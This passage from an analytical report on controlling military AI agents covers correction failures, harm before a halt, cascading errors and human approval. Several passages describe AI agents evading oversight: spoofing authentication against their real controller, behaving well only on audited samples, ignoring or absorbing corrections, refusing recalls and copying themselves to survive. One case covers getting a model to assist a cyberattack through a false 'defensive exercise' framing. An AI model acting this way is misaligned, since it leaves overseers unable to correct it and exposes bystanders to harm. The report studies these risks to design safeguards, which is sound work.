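People can fail to correct an agent when their picture of the situation, which STPA calls the process model, is wrong. For example, suspects may adopt a new code, so the agent misses more plots while its controllers still believe its old test results. A wrong picture can also lead controllers to make a hazardous correction. If the agent discovers patterns that predict plots better than the agency's chosen terms do, the controllers may notice unflagged chats that contain those terms, assume the agent is failing and force it back to the worse method.

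A command to correct an agent can be delayed or blocked before it takes effect. Controllers may decide on the right change but have to wait for it to be tested, approved and installed. For example, suspects who change their vocabulary every week can stay ahead of an agency that takes a month to update the terms its agent uses. Barrett and colleagues also describe an agent that manipulates the authentication check to treat its real controller as an impostor.

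An agent may receive a command and not carry it out. In one example, developers trained the agent to value privacy highly, so it leaves out flags that would identify the people in a chat. In another version, it ignores an instruction to flag a certain term because it predicts that the false alarms would overwhelm the staff. The agent may be right about the false alarms, but its controllers no longer decide what it does.

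The agency's "sensor" is the people who read samples of the chats the agent did not flag. If they check 2% of these chats at random, they will see about one missed plot in 50. If the agent can predict which chats they will read, it can behave well on those and they will see none. It could also alter the text of a chat so that its decision looks correct. The agency's records would then show no errors, and it would not know what it was missing.

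Feedback can mislead people without any deception. Scharre recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a repair tag covered the light that showed the position of an emergency cooling valve. The operators took eight minutes to discover that the valve was closed. The light for another valve failed, and they took two hours and twenty minutes to learn that this valve was stuck open. Meanwhile, they took some steps that were reasonable given what their instruments showed but later proved wrong.

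Delays occur at every point in the control loop. If an agent acts much faster than its controller can respond, the controller has to predict what the agent will do, and predictions about a complex system are often poor. Barrett and colleagues therefore expect commands with the wrong timing or duration to be especially hard to prevent.

Several of these weaknesses can exist for years before a single event exposes them. Fixing only the part that failed last leaves the other weaknesses in place, so Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a review whenever the system changes.

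The example raises useful questions but gives no evidence of how often such failures happen, because both the agency and the agent's behaviour are fictional. The analysis covers one simple loop during normal operation and leaves out groups of agents and agents that modify themselves. STAMP also treats every breach of a safety limit as a loss of control, whether the cause is a cracked camera or a disobedient agent. This broad definition helps engineers who want to find every hazard, but it doesn't help investigators work out which safeguard was missing.

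### How much harm an agent does before it stops

The harm an agent does before people halt it depends on how fast it does harm and how long they take:

harm before halt = *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄)

Here *r* is the rate of harmful actions, and the four times are how long it takes people to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent, reach it with a command and bring it to a stop. Suppose a drone attacks two wrong targets a minute. Its operator needs three minutes to notice and one to decide, the command takes thirty seconds to arrive, and the drone takes another thirty seconds to stop. In those five minutes, the drone attacks ten wrong targets.

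Halving both the transmission time and the stopping time would reduce the total from ten to nine, while halving the time to notice would reduce it to seven. Passive loss mainly lengthens the time people take to notice and decide, while an agent that resists correction takes longer to halt. When an agent conceals what it is doing, people also take longer to notice.

The rate of harm affects how quickly the operator notices it. If only one engagement in four is wrong, the drone does harm more slowly, but its operator will probably take longer to see a pattern of errors among the correct engagements. Ammunition also limits the total harm. A drone with six missiles, firing two a minute, would launch its last one after three minutes. If the operator noticed the problem only then, a better stop command would not save anyone.

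This calculation quantifies what Scharre calls damage potential, the damage a failing system can do before someone corrects it. Scharre says this depends on the weapon's power, speed, ammunition and range, and on the form of human control. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each engagement, so a person who spots the first error can prevent the next. A supervised weapon continues until someone intervenes, so the harm grows with every minute of delay. Nobody can intervene while a fully autonomous weapon carries out its task, so it could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

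Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a munition that circles while it searches, can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours and chooses its own target. If operators discover a targeting error, they can stop launching either weapon, but they may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air. Twenty faulty Harpies could therefore hit up to twenty wrong targets after operators discover the error, and a fault shared by a whole fleet could lead to more.

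Scharre cites the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as evidence that a person can limit the damage without preventing the first error. In his account, operators regained control once they saw the system misbehaving, which kept isolated mistakes from becoming mass fratricide. "Regained control" is somewhat generous, because the operators could stop a battery within minutes but the Army had not corrected the causes. The day after the first shootdown, of a Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. The second fatal shootdown followed about a week later.

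### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, caused its automated trading system to flood the stock market with unintended orders. The firm lost about $460 million from 45 minutes of trading, or roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm explains why the halt took so long. Technicians had installed the new code on seven of eight servers, and the eighth still ran an obsolete function. The system made more than four million trades while processing 212 customer orders. Staff looked for the cause while trading continued. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem worse because those servers then began to run the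 obsolete function too.

Knight's staff did not accurately understand the fault, and their correction increased *r* when it should have reduced it. Transmission time was not the problem, because they had access to the machines. The rate of $10 million a minute is therefore only an average, since *r* changed during the incident. Part of the loss also came afterwards, when the firm had to close the positions it had opened by mistake. The case supports the idea that delay multiplies harm, but it does not show that harm grows at a constant rate.

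A fast stop command solves only part of this problem. If a company could halt an agent's output within 35 seconds of an order, it could still lose about $6 million in that time at Knight's average rate of loss. Someone must also notice that the order is necessary, which can take far longer, as in the two-month delay over the false police tip. Halting an agent's output also does not undo what it has already sent.

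An automatic limit can shorten the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading when a price moves too quickly. Scharre notes that more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Nobody can impose such a pause on both sides in a war, so Scharre argues that armed forces have to build limits into their own weapons. For instance, a drone might hold its fire after three engagements in five minutes until a person confirms that it should continue. An enemy who learned of this limit could use three cheap decoys to make the drone stop firing.

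### Agents that accept a correction but barely change

A command can reach an agent on time and still have little effect. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that military agents built on language models can fail in ways that older automation could not, and lists six such failures. A drone that flies between fixed points, for example, cannot absorb a correction into its plan, because it has no plan.

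| Failure | What happens | How it might look at the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it | The drone turns ambulances back |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes its behaviour | It acknowledges an order to leave the east road and keeps circling nearby |
| Belief resistance | The agent gives its own evidence more weight than the operator's judgement | It still treats a tractor as a carrier after the officer has identified it |
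| Commitment irreversibility | Small permitted steps add up to something nobody can undo | It reports a target, moves closer and alerts the artillery |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | The officer gives orders for a position it left an hour ago |
| Cascade severance | One agent's odd behaviour makes others defensive, and they resist correction too | Other drones treat a recall as an enemy trick |

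To detect absorbed corrections, Sahoo proposes a *correction impact ratio*, which is the change in behaviour that a correction produces divided by the change the operator intended. If the officer tells the drone to move 50% of its camera time from the east road to the bridge and it moves 20%, the ratio is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4. A value of 1 means the correction worked fully, and a value near 0 means the agent absorbed it. Sahoo would require at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones before certifying a system.

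The ratio is useful because it measures what the agent does rather than whether it acknowledged the order. It works better for adjustments than for stop orders. If a drone would have fired ten more shots but fires only one after an order to cease fire, it scores 0.9 and passes, even though it disobeyed the order. For stop orders, the required score must be exactly 1.

Sahoo's *irreversibility budget* limits harm even when nobody has noticed a problem. Each action is scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for actions that are harder to undo. The system adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. If each strike scores 1 and the budget is 5, the drone in the earlier example would pause after five strikes, instead of making ten before the operator's command took effect. However, the budget also limits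 justified strikes, and its usefulness depends on people scoring actions sensibly in advance.

Sahoo combines six measures, one for each failure, into a control quality score equal to the lowest of them. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, operators check the agents more often. Below 0.6, the agents may take only actions that people can reverse, and below 0.2 they enter a safe state. Software outside the agents enforces these restrictions, so the agents' reasoning cannot override them.

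In a worked scenario, eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. At 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target. Three drones accept the data as real, and the score falls to 0.64. At 28 minutes, the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. One of the three shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from it, and the score drops to 0.58, which restricts the whole group. At 33 minutes, the commander resets that drone's beliefs about the target, and by 45 minutes the score is back to 0.86.

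Sahoo chose these numbers to illustrate how the parts of the framework fit together, and did not measure them on real drones. They also show a weakness in the design, because with these settings a drone could ignore more than half of a correction without setting off the alarm meant to catch this. The disobedient drone's ratio of 0.4 is below the requirement of 0.6, but the dashboard divides 0.4 by 0.6 and displays 0.67, which is above its own alarm level of 0.6. The restriction came into force only because a separate measure, the gap between the drones' beliefs and the commander's, had fallen to 0.58.

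The framework also assumes that the commander is right. In the scenario, the target is false, so resetting the drone's beliefs is correct. If the drone had found a real ambush, the same reset would have erased the warning. Sahoo wants agents to present their evidence when they disagree and then defer to an explicit override. This leaves the decision to a person, who can still be wrong, as the intelligence agency's mistaken correction shows.

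### Stop commands and lost radio links

Stopping an armed aircraft can mean making it hold its fire, break off one attack, fly home or shut down. Shutting down in the air would drop a loaded weapon on whatever is below. Designers have to give each of these actions its own command and decide which one the emergency button sends. Holding fire is usually the safest choice because it prevents the next attack and leaves the aircraft flying.

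A hold-fire command should go to a simple device between the agent and the weapon, not to the agent's planning software. The device would cut the firing circuit, so the agent could not disregard the command. It should also report whether the circuit is open. Operators can test the device before each flight, which would also reveal any fault unnoticed since the last emergency.

Stopping the launcher does not stop a missile already in flight unless that missile has its own communications link. Scharre describes an attack on a suspected Serbian radar in April 1999, in which an American F-15E crew steered a bomb using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. If the link, the picture or the steering had failed before then, the bomb would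 have continued towards the church.

Every remote command depends on a communication link, and in war links fail because of hills, distance, damage and jamming. A drone therefore needs instructions for what to do when it loses the link, and each option has drawbacks.

| When the link is lost | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | Jamming cannot protect the target | Nobody can recall the drone |
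| Hold fire and circle | No new attacks without supervision | The drone is exposed and runs down its power |
| Return to base | The army keeps the aircraft | The bridge loses its guard |
| Land immediately | The flight ends quickly | The enemy may capture the drone, or it may land on people |

Designers also have to decide how long the signal must be missing before the drone treats the link as lost. A two-second limit would disarm the drone whenever it passed behind a hill. At two engagements a minute, a two-minute limit would allow four more after the signal disappeared. Designers can partly avoid this dilemma by setting different limits for firing and flying. The drone could hold its fire after two seconds without a signal, resume when the signal returns, and head home only after ten minutes without one.

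Sahoo's drones exchange a summary of their state with the operator every 15 minutes, and a drone that misses a checkpoint may take only reversible actions. That interval may be reasonable for surveillance. But if an armed drone lost its link just after a checkpoint and had no other way to detect the loss, it could carry out 30 engagements before the next checkpoint, at a rate of two a minute. An armed drone would therefore need a much shorter interval or a small irreversibility budget.

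Armed forces do not always want a drone to hold its fire when it loses contact. Scharre points out that they may choose a fully autonomous weapon because they expect the enemy to cut communications. Commanders then have to control the weapon before launch by limiting where it can go, how long it can fly and what it carries. An unresponsive weapon can do damage even if it has attacked nobody. Scharre cites the weapons researcher John Borrie, who compares such a weapon to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys. Its owners have to keep away from the area, much as they would from a minefield laid by accident.

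### Whether strict loss of control is a remote danger

Strict loss of control seems a remote risk for the weapons in use today, because it would require a system that could evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, two of the abilities listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A drone that cannot refuel itself, build ammunition or copy its software to another machine will stop within hours, regardless of what its model computes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that there is no hard evidence yet of AI's potential for loss of control. According to the Safety Report, experts differ greatly on its likelihood.

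People can lose control of a weapon without an AI taking control of anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption by an AI system can be enough. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call loss of control in complex automated systems an established engineering challenge, citing accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices in which events moved too fast for the operators. Apollo Research adds that an ordinary malfunction could trigger a serious loss of control even if developers had succeeded in giving AI the right goals.

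Both positions are sound because they concern different degrees of loss of control. Limits on fuel and ammunition are strong evidence against a permanent loss, but they would hardly prevent ten wrongful engagements in five minutes. A deviation or a bounded loss requires only a weapon that acts faster than people can correct it, and armed forces already have such weapons. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make it a national security priority. This is a judgement about how much risk to accept, not an estimate of the probability. Armed forces have reason to improve their stop commands whatever the probability is.

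The physical limits also protect people less when the agent is software on a network. An agent that defends an army's computers doesn't run out of ammunition or battery power. It may also be able to reach other machines, and switching off one server might not stop it if it is already working on another. For these agents, the argument that strict loss of control is a remote possibility depends on what the models can do and which systems people let them reach, and a software update can change both.

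## How one error spreads when many agents are linked

A patrol drone with six missiles can attack at most six wrong targets before someone rearms it. When hundreds of drones are linked to one another and to one headquarters, a single mistake can do far more damage. The mistake can spread because every drone runs the same model, because the drones react to one another, or because one bad order reaches the whole force.

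### Three ways an error grows

Suppose 100 drones each check one vehicle a day, and their model mislabels 1% of vehicles. If the errors are independent, the fleet averages one a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about 1 in 13 million. But suppose the errors all come from a haze that covers the whole front on one day in a hundred. The fleet still averages one error a day, but it makes none on the 99 clear days and 100 on the hazy one. A test that measures only the average would give the same result for both fleets.

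When many agents share a model, an error in it is a common-cause failure across a whole fleet instead of a pair of parts. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) describe a similar weakness in headquarters, which they call "algorithmic monoculture", in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. When commanders rely on the same models, the army loses the variety of thinking that would let somebody notice what the models miss. A shared model has the advantage that engineers can correct a mistake everywhere with one update, but a faulty update spreads just as easily.

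Agents that react to one another can turn a single false alarm into many. Suppose a drone that goes on alert sends a warning to every drone within radio range, and each warning causes one in ten of those drones to go on alert and send its own. With five drones in range, each alert causes 0.5 more on average, and a false alarm leads to about two alerts in total. With nine in range, the total is about ten. With eleven, each alert causes 1.1 more on average, and the number keeps growing until the group runs out of drones to alarm. If each round takes two seconds, the drones send about 117 new alerts in the fiftieth round, less than two minutes after the mistake.

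Adding two drones is enough to turn a contained error into one that keeps spreading, and no test of a single drone would reveal this. Designers can prevent the spread by having drones react only to warnings from the drone that made the sighting, not to warnings passed on by others. The false alarm would then convince about one other drone and spread no further, but real warnings would also fail to reach drones too far away to hear the first one.

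A bad order can spread without any fault in the agents. Suppose a general orders 20 gun batteries to shell a town, and each battery's officer has a 30% chance of refusing. On average 14 batteries fire, and the chance that nobody refuses is less than 1 in 1,000. If the army automates the batteries and puts one officer in charge of every five, only four people can refuse, and the chance that none does rises to 24%. If agents that always obey replace those four officers, all 20 batteries fire every time. These figures assume that each officer decides independently. Real officers share training and loyalties, so their decisions are partly linked, but the chance of an objection still falls when fewer people can refuse.

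### Torges on single points of failure

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that automation could remove a protection that armies take for granted. Officers break a large order, such as "take and hold this island", into smaller ones as it travels down the chain of command. Subordinates must generally obey so that the army can act as one, but they have a little room for judgement. They can question an order that does not fit what they see, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is plainly unlawful, so a corrupted order doesn't automatically reach every unit.

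Agents that obey perfectly leave no room for refusal. Torges sees automation starting at the bottom of the chain of command, where one crewed aircraft directs several drones in place of pilots who could have refused orders. Next, a lead drone takes an order to suppress the air defences in a sector and divides the work among a swarm. Nothing in principle prevents armies from automating each higher level too, until one person at the top commands a fully autonomous force. This could happen even if nobody wants it, because each step promises more capability at lower cost and a rival's progress makes it harder to hold back.

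Whoever controls the top of such a force controls all of it. Torges names three threats: an outside enemy who hacks into it, an insider who uses it to stage a coup, and an AI system in the chain that makes a catastrophic mistake or pursues its own aims. The danger rises well before all the officers are gone, because a few command posts are easier to compromise than a thousand.

Torges somewhat overstates the safety of today's armed forces in claiming that no single mistake or illegal order can cause a catastrophe because officers and soldiers can exercise independent judgement. Soldiers have carried out many unlawful orders, and, as Torges points out, nuclear weapons already put overwhelming force in a few hands. But one person's doubt can matter a great deal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 discounted a missile attack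 warning and did not report it up the chain because he knew the warning system was new and untested. Petrov doubted a machine's report rather than an order, but an obedient agent in his place would have passed the alarm on.

### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from how nuclear states control their weapons. *Integrity of command* means the force acts only on genuine orders. It relies on authentication and protecting the systems that carry orders, so it does not stop a bad order from someone with real authority.

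*Containment* limits how much of the force any one command post can control. If an army divides 1,000 drones into ten equal groups, each with its own keys and command post, an intruder who breaks into one post gains control of only 100. But if all ten groups run the same software, one flaw could expose them all, so Torges also advises against letting the groups share a single vulnerability. Following that advice means paying for several designs and accepting that the groups may work together less smoothly.

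*Soundness of command* is a check on the order itself. An army can require more than one party to agree before it commits the force, or it can let lower-level units refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. Of the three safeguards, this is the one aimed at a commander who has full authority and uses it badly.

Commanders have good reason to pay for integrity and containment, because both protect their own control. They often resist soundness of command because it constrains them, and it typically can't be introduced without their agreement. Some of their objections are reasonable, since a second approval takes time and in war the second person may be dead or out of contact. But a leader planning a coup could raise the same objections, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Such a check is therefore easiest to introduce before the force exists, when today's leaders do not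 know who will command it.

### Obedience against refusal

An agent that always obeys is easier to control because it returns when its officer recalls it, but it will also shell a town if a general orders it to. Giving it the ability to refuse an order like that creates a risk that it will also refuse a recall, perhaps because it judges the recall to be forged or unlawful. People would then have lost control of the agent through a feature they added for safety.

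Much of this conflict disappears if an agent, such as a patrol drone, can refuse an order to fire but never an order to hold fire. This rule suits weapons that do little harm by waiting, but it is dangerous for air defences, because an insider could order every battery to stand down just before an attack and the agents would have to obey. Requiring a second person to approve any order that switches off a whole defence is a better check than leaving the decision to the agents.

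Agents will also refuse some orders by mistake. Suppose a commander gives 1,000 orders to fire, of which two are unlawful, and an agent refuses 90% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. It will probably stop both unlawful orders, but it will also block about ten lawful ones. Those ten false refusals matter little if one of the unlawful orders would have destroyed a town, but they matter a great deal if the lawful orders would have protected soldiers under attack. Narrow grounds for refusal reduce false refusals, but an enemy can learn and exploit them more easily, for example by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks.

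Agents that can refuse may not replace the independent judgements that Torges describes. If all 20 batteries run copies of one model and receive the same order with the same information, they will probably all refuse or all fire. If they do all act alike and the chance of refusal is 30%, the chance that no battery refuses is 70%, compared with less than 0.1% for 20 officers who decide independently. An army that wants several independent judgements needs either people or models that fail in different ways.

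### When each agent leaves the check to another

A team of agents can also produce a harmful result without receiving a bad order, because each agent does its own part and none checks the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. The manager split the work into eight parts, one for each programmer. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. The experiment covered five Anthropic models, typically with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

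In one task, the agents had to write software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No software could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average cost to $1,445. The result therefore showed which goal the agents had given up.

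Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught fell by about 59 percentage points, or roughly 17 of the 28 patients. It fell by 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but by only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

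Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams ran the complete sepsis software less often, so they noticed fewer of its failures. When they did notice one, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as another agent's job. This is partly because developers train agents to stay within their assigned task, which is normally good behaviour.

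The table gives the results for the sepsis task, adjusted for differences between the models. The last column shows how much of each improvement disappeared once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | +24.1 points | 84% |
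| Team with a group chat | +12.5 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work. Unlike the lead, the document seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious in its own part, which may be why the two worked best together. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. On a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the scores of Opus 4.1 teams above the single-agent score.

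The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is good on the sepsis task and weaker elsewhere. On the news task, testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. Another AI model classified the agents' behaviour. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but it knew each run's result beforehand, which may have influenced its classifications. All five models came from one company.

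A military team could divide its work similarly, with one agent labelling vehicles, another choosing targets and a third assigning weapons. The third might see that a target looks like an ambulance and assign a missile anyway, because identification is not its job. A safety lead could stop this, but a lead with power over every part of an armed system is also the kind of single point of failure Torges warns about. An army could let the lead stop an attack but not start one. The experiment did not test such a limited role, since its leads could change anything.

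### The case for a catastrophic loss of control

An error in linked software can spread further than one in linked drones, because software can copy itself. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that this makes military AI cyber agents a more plausible route to catastrophe than killer robots or a future superintelligence. They define a military AI cyber agent as an AI that plans and carries out network attacks with no human involvement.

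The argument has four steps. First, software does not have the physical limits that soon stop a rogue drone. Second, existing AI can do most of the separate jobs in a cyberattack, so what remains is mainly to combine them. Third, states have reasons to build such agents, to aim them at power, water and fuel supplies, and to deploy them before they are fully tested. Fourth, an agent that has spread copies of itself across the world's networks could survive almost any attempt to remove it, because defenders would have to find every copy.

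The step about physical limits is sound, and events since 2025 have strengthened the claim that such agents are feasible. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one, and thought the final stage, deciding what to do inside a target's network, was the hardest to automate. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes an attack, disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI model did most of the work of breaking into about thirty organisations, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. A group linked to a state got the model to cooperate by presenting the attack as an authorised defensive exercise. But people still directed the attack, and the model was a commercial service whose developer could cut off their access.

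The claim about states' motives is plausible but incomplete. States do threaten one another's infrastructure, and a small country might value an agent that would retaliate even after an enemy had destroyed its government. But an agent that spreads beyond its target can also damage the state that released it. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread around the world and hit companies in Russia, the country that Western governments blame for releasing it. The risk of such damage gives states a reason to want agents they can restrain, though it did not prevent NotPetya.

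The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an agent could survive this way. Large models need powerful computers, and splitting one across many distant machines makes it slow and unreliable. Dubber and Lazar accept this but call it an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years. Some object that defenders would notice such large programs moving around, and they reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes of data from companies without being detected in time. But a large model running for months is easier to notice than files being copied once, because it keeps using computing power that somebody is paying for. Nobody has shown that an agent could survive while defenders were looking for it.

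Another objection is that such agents would make too many errors to work. Dubber and Lazar answer that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because network traffic follows set formats, and that much simpler programs have caused enormous damage. WannaCry and NotPetya could not adapt, yet together they cost more than $14 billion. The models in the 2026 break-ins handled the technical work well but misjudged whose systems they were attacking, which suggests that an unreliable agent could be more dangerous to bystanders than a reliable one.

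Dubber and Lazar do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and their definition of a catastrophic risk includes events of unknown probability. Their case is strong enough to justify the precautions they recommend, such as dividing the networks that run essential services and keeping manual controls for water and power. These precautions would also help against ordinary hackers and equipment failures. They doubt that a ban would work, because states could easily hide such programs and leaked code spreads quickly.

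### The US Army's plans

The US Army is seeking a system that partly fits this description. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), an Intercept article based on documents the publication obtained, reports that Army Cyber Command is developing a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would move through an adversary's computer systems and "neutralize" targets, which could mean temporarily or permanently disabling a threat, or deleting it. A document for potential contractors describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. David Krueger, a machine learning professor and founder of a group that campaigns to halt AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI such a mandate is "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have knowingly attacked unintended targets.

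Public records support the outline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found an event page stating that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". The Army and its partner organisation chose one company's bid on 8 October from 65 initial proposals. In their slides, a prototype was due about 23 November, roughly six months after the planned start of work, but the contract was not yet in place in October, so that date had probably slipped. The slides also describe software that can copy itself to other devices. Copying itself within a target's network is far from surviving worldwide, but Dubber and Lazar's argument depends most on this ability to self-copy.

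The command's leader, Lt. Gen. Eubank, said in October that all of its present agents' work has a human in the loop, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. A board within the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. In August Eubank had told reporters that the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", as DefenseScoop reported. Eubank was describing current practice, while the ECHOTRIBBLE documents describe a future tool, so the two accounts don't contradict each other. But daily supervision is much harder for an agent working inside an enemy's network, where every message it sends back could reveal it.

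### Escalation faster than leaders can intervene

The loop of false alarms among friendly drones can also form between two opposing forces, and then no single commander can switch it off. Suppose each side sets its agents to answer any build-up near the border with a force 10% larger, and each response takes 20 seconds. If the two sides' leaders need 15 minutes to reach one another by telephone, the agents would have responded 45 times by then. If the build-up began with ten drones, the 45th response would call for about 730. All the agents would have followed their orders exactly, and each side's records would show that it had only responded to the other.

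The best-measured precedent is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. That September, a joint investigation by the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the fall to a nervous market and an automated program that began selling at 2:32 p.m. The program had 75,000 stock-index futures contracts to sell, worth about $4.1 billion, and was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

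High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price of the futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in them for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

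Deliberate deception may have contributed to the crash. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, which can mislead other traders' programs. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but experts disagree about how much his orders mattered that day. In a military loop, each side would have reason to feed the other's agents false signals.

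The comparison understates the danger in war in some respects. The exchange had authority over all the traders and could stop them at once, but as Scharre points out, nobody can impose a pause on both sides in a war. A missile strike also can't be reversed the way a trade can be cancelled. Prices recovered because falling prices attract buyers, whereas no equivalent group profits from calming a growing battle.

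In other respects the comparison overstates the danger. Drones take minutes to fly to a border and armies have limited numbers of them, so physical forces cannot repeat an exchange thousands of times a second. If the two sides in the example had only 100 drones each, the build-up would end after about 25 responses, or a little over eight minutes. Agents attacking each other's networks have fewer such limits, so market speeds are a better guide to how fast they could escalate.

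Nuclear weapons are the most serious case, but the evidence is mostly hypothetical. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes a King's College London study in which language models chose to use nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated crises, but it rejects the alarm that followed. A model's choices in a simulation are weak evidence of what a state would do, and Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear powers have publicly favoured keeping AI out of launch decisions. A conventional or cyber exchange that escalated too quickly could still leave leaders facing a nuclear decision with very little time to make it.

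Leaders who understand these dangers may also be more careful about where they use AI. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* makes this counter-argument, and adds that there is only early evidence of how armed forces will bring AI into their nuclear systems. It suggests that the optimistic and pessimistic views could each be right at different stages of a technology's life. Caution is most likely while a system is new, as Petrov's was. After years without a false alarm, officers may trust the system enough to let it respond on its own.

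## Whether human approval catches an agent's errors

Human approval, which requires a person to confirm an action before an AI agent carries it out, is the most commonly proposed safeguard. In principle, it guards against all three kinds of failure. A reviewer could recognise the tractor that a drone has labelled an armoured carrier, notice that an order to keep a bridge clear now covers ambulances, and keep control of an agent that can do nothing without permission. But it works only if the reviewer has time to check, information that doesn't come from the agent, and the authority to refuse.

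### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the drone at the bridge sends the officer a request for permission to attack. The screen shows a picture full of glare, the label "armoured carrier" and a confidence score of 96%. The officer has ten seconds to answer.

The officer could check by radioing a scout near the road, but that takes a minute. Within ten seconds, the officer can only guess whether the drone is usually right. Many requests can leave too little time, just as a short deadline can. If a team needs 30 minutes to check one target, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or a full day and night for about 21 teams. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that soldiers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts that the soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp",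 although the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The Israeli army has denied using AI to identify people as terrorists.

More time would not help an officer who has only the drone's picture, because the glare that misled the model also hides the tractor from a person. For the same reason, five officers looking at that picture are hardly better than one. The 96% score adds no further evidence, since it comes from the same model as the label. A scout's report or a thermal image would help because glare doesn't affect either.

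Standing means that the officer has the authority to refuse and can use it without risking their career. If superiors question every refusal and never question an approval, approving is always the safe choice for the officer. The system must also treat silence as a refusal. The Patriot batteries of 2003 did the opposite and fired unless somebody stopped them.

### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

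In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had written with the help of AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources familiar with the episode.

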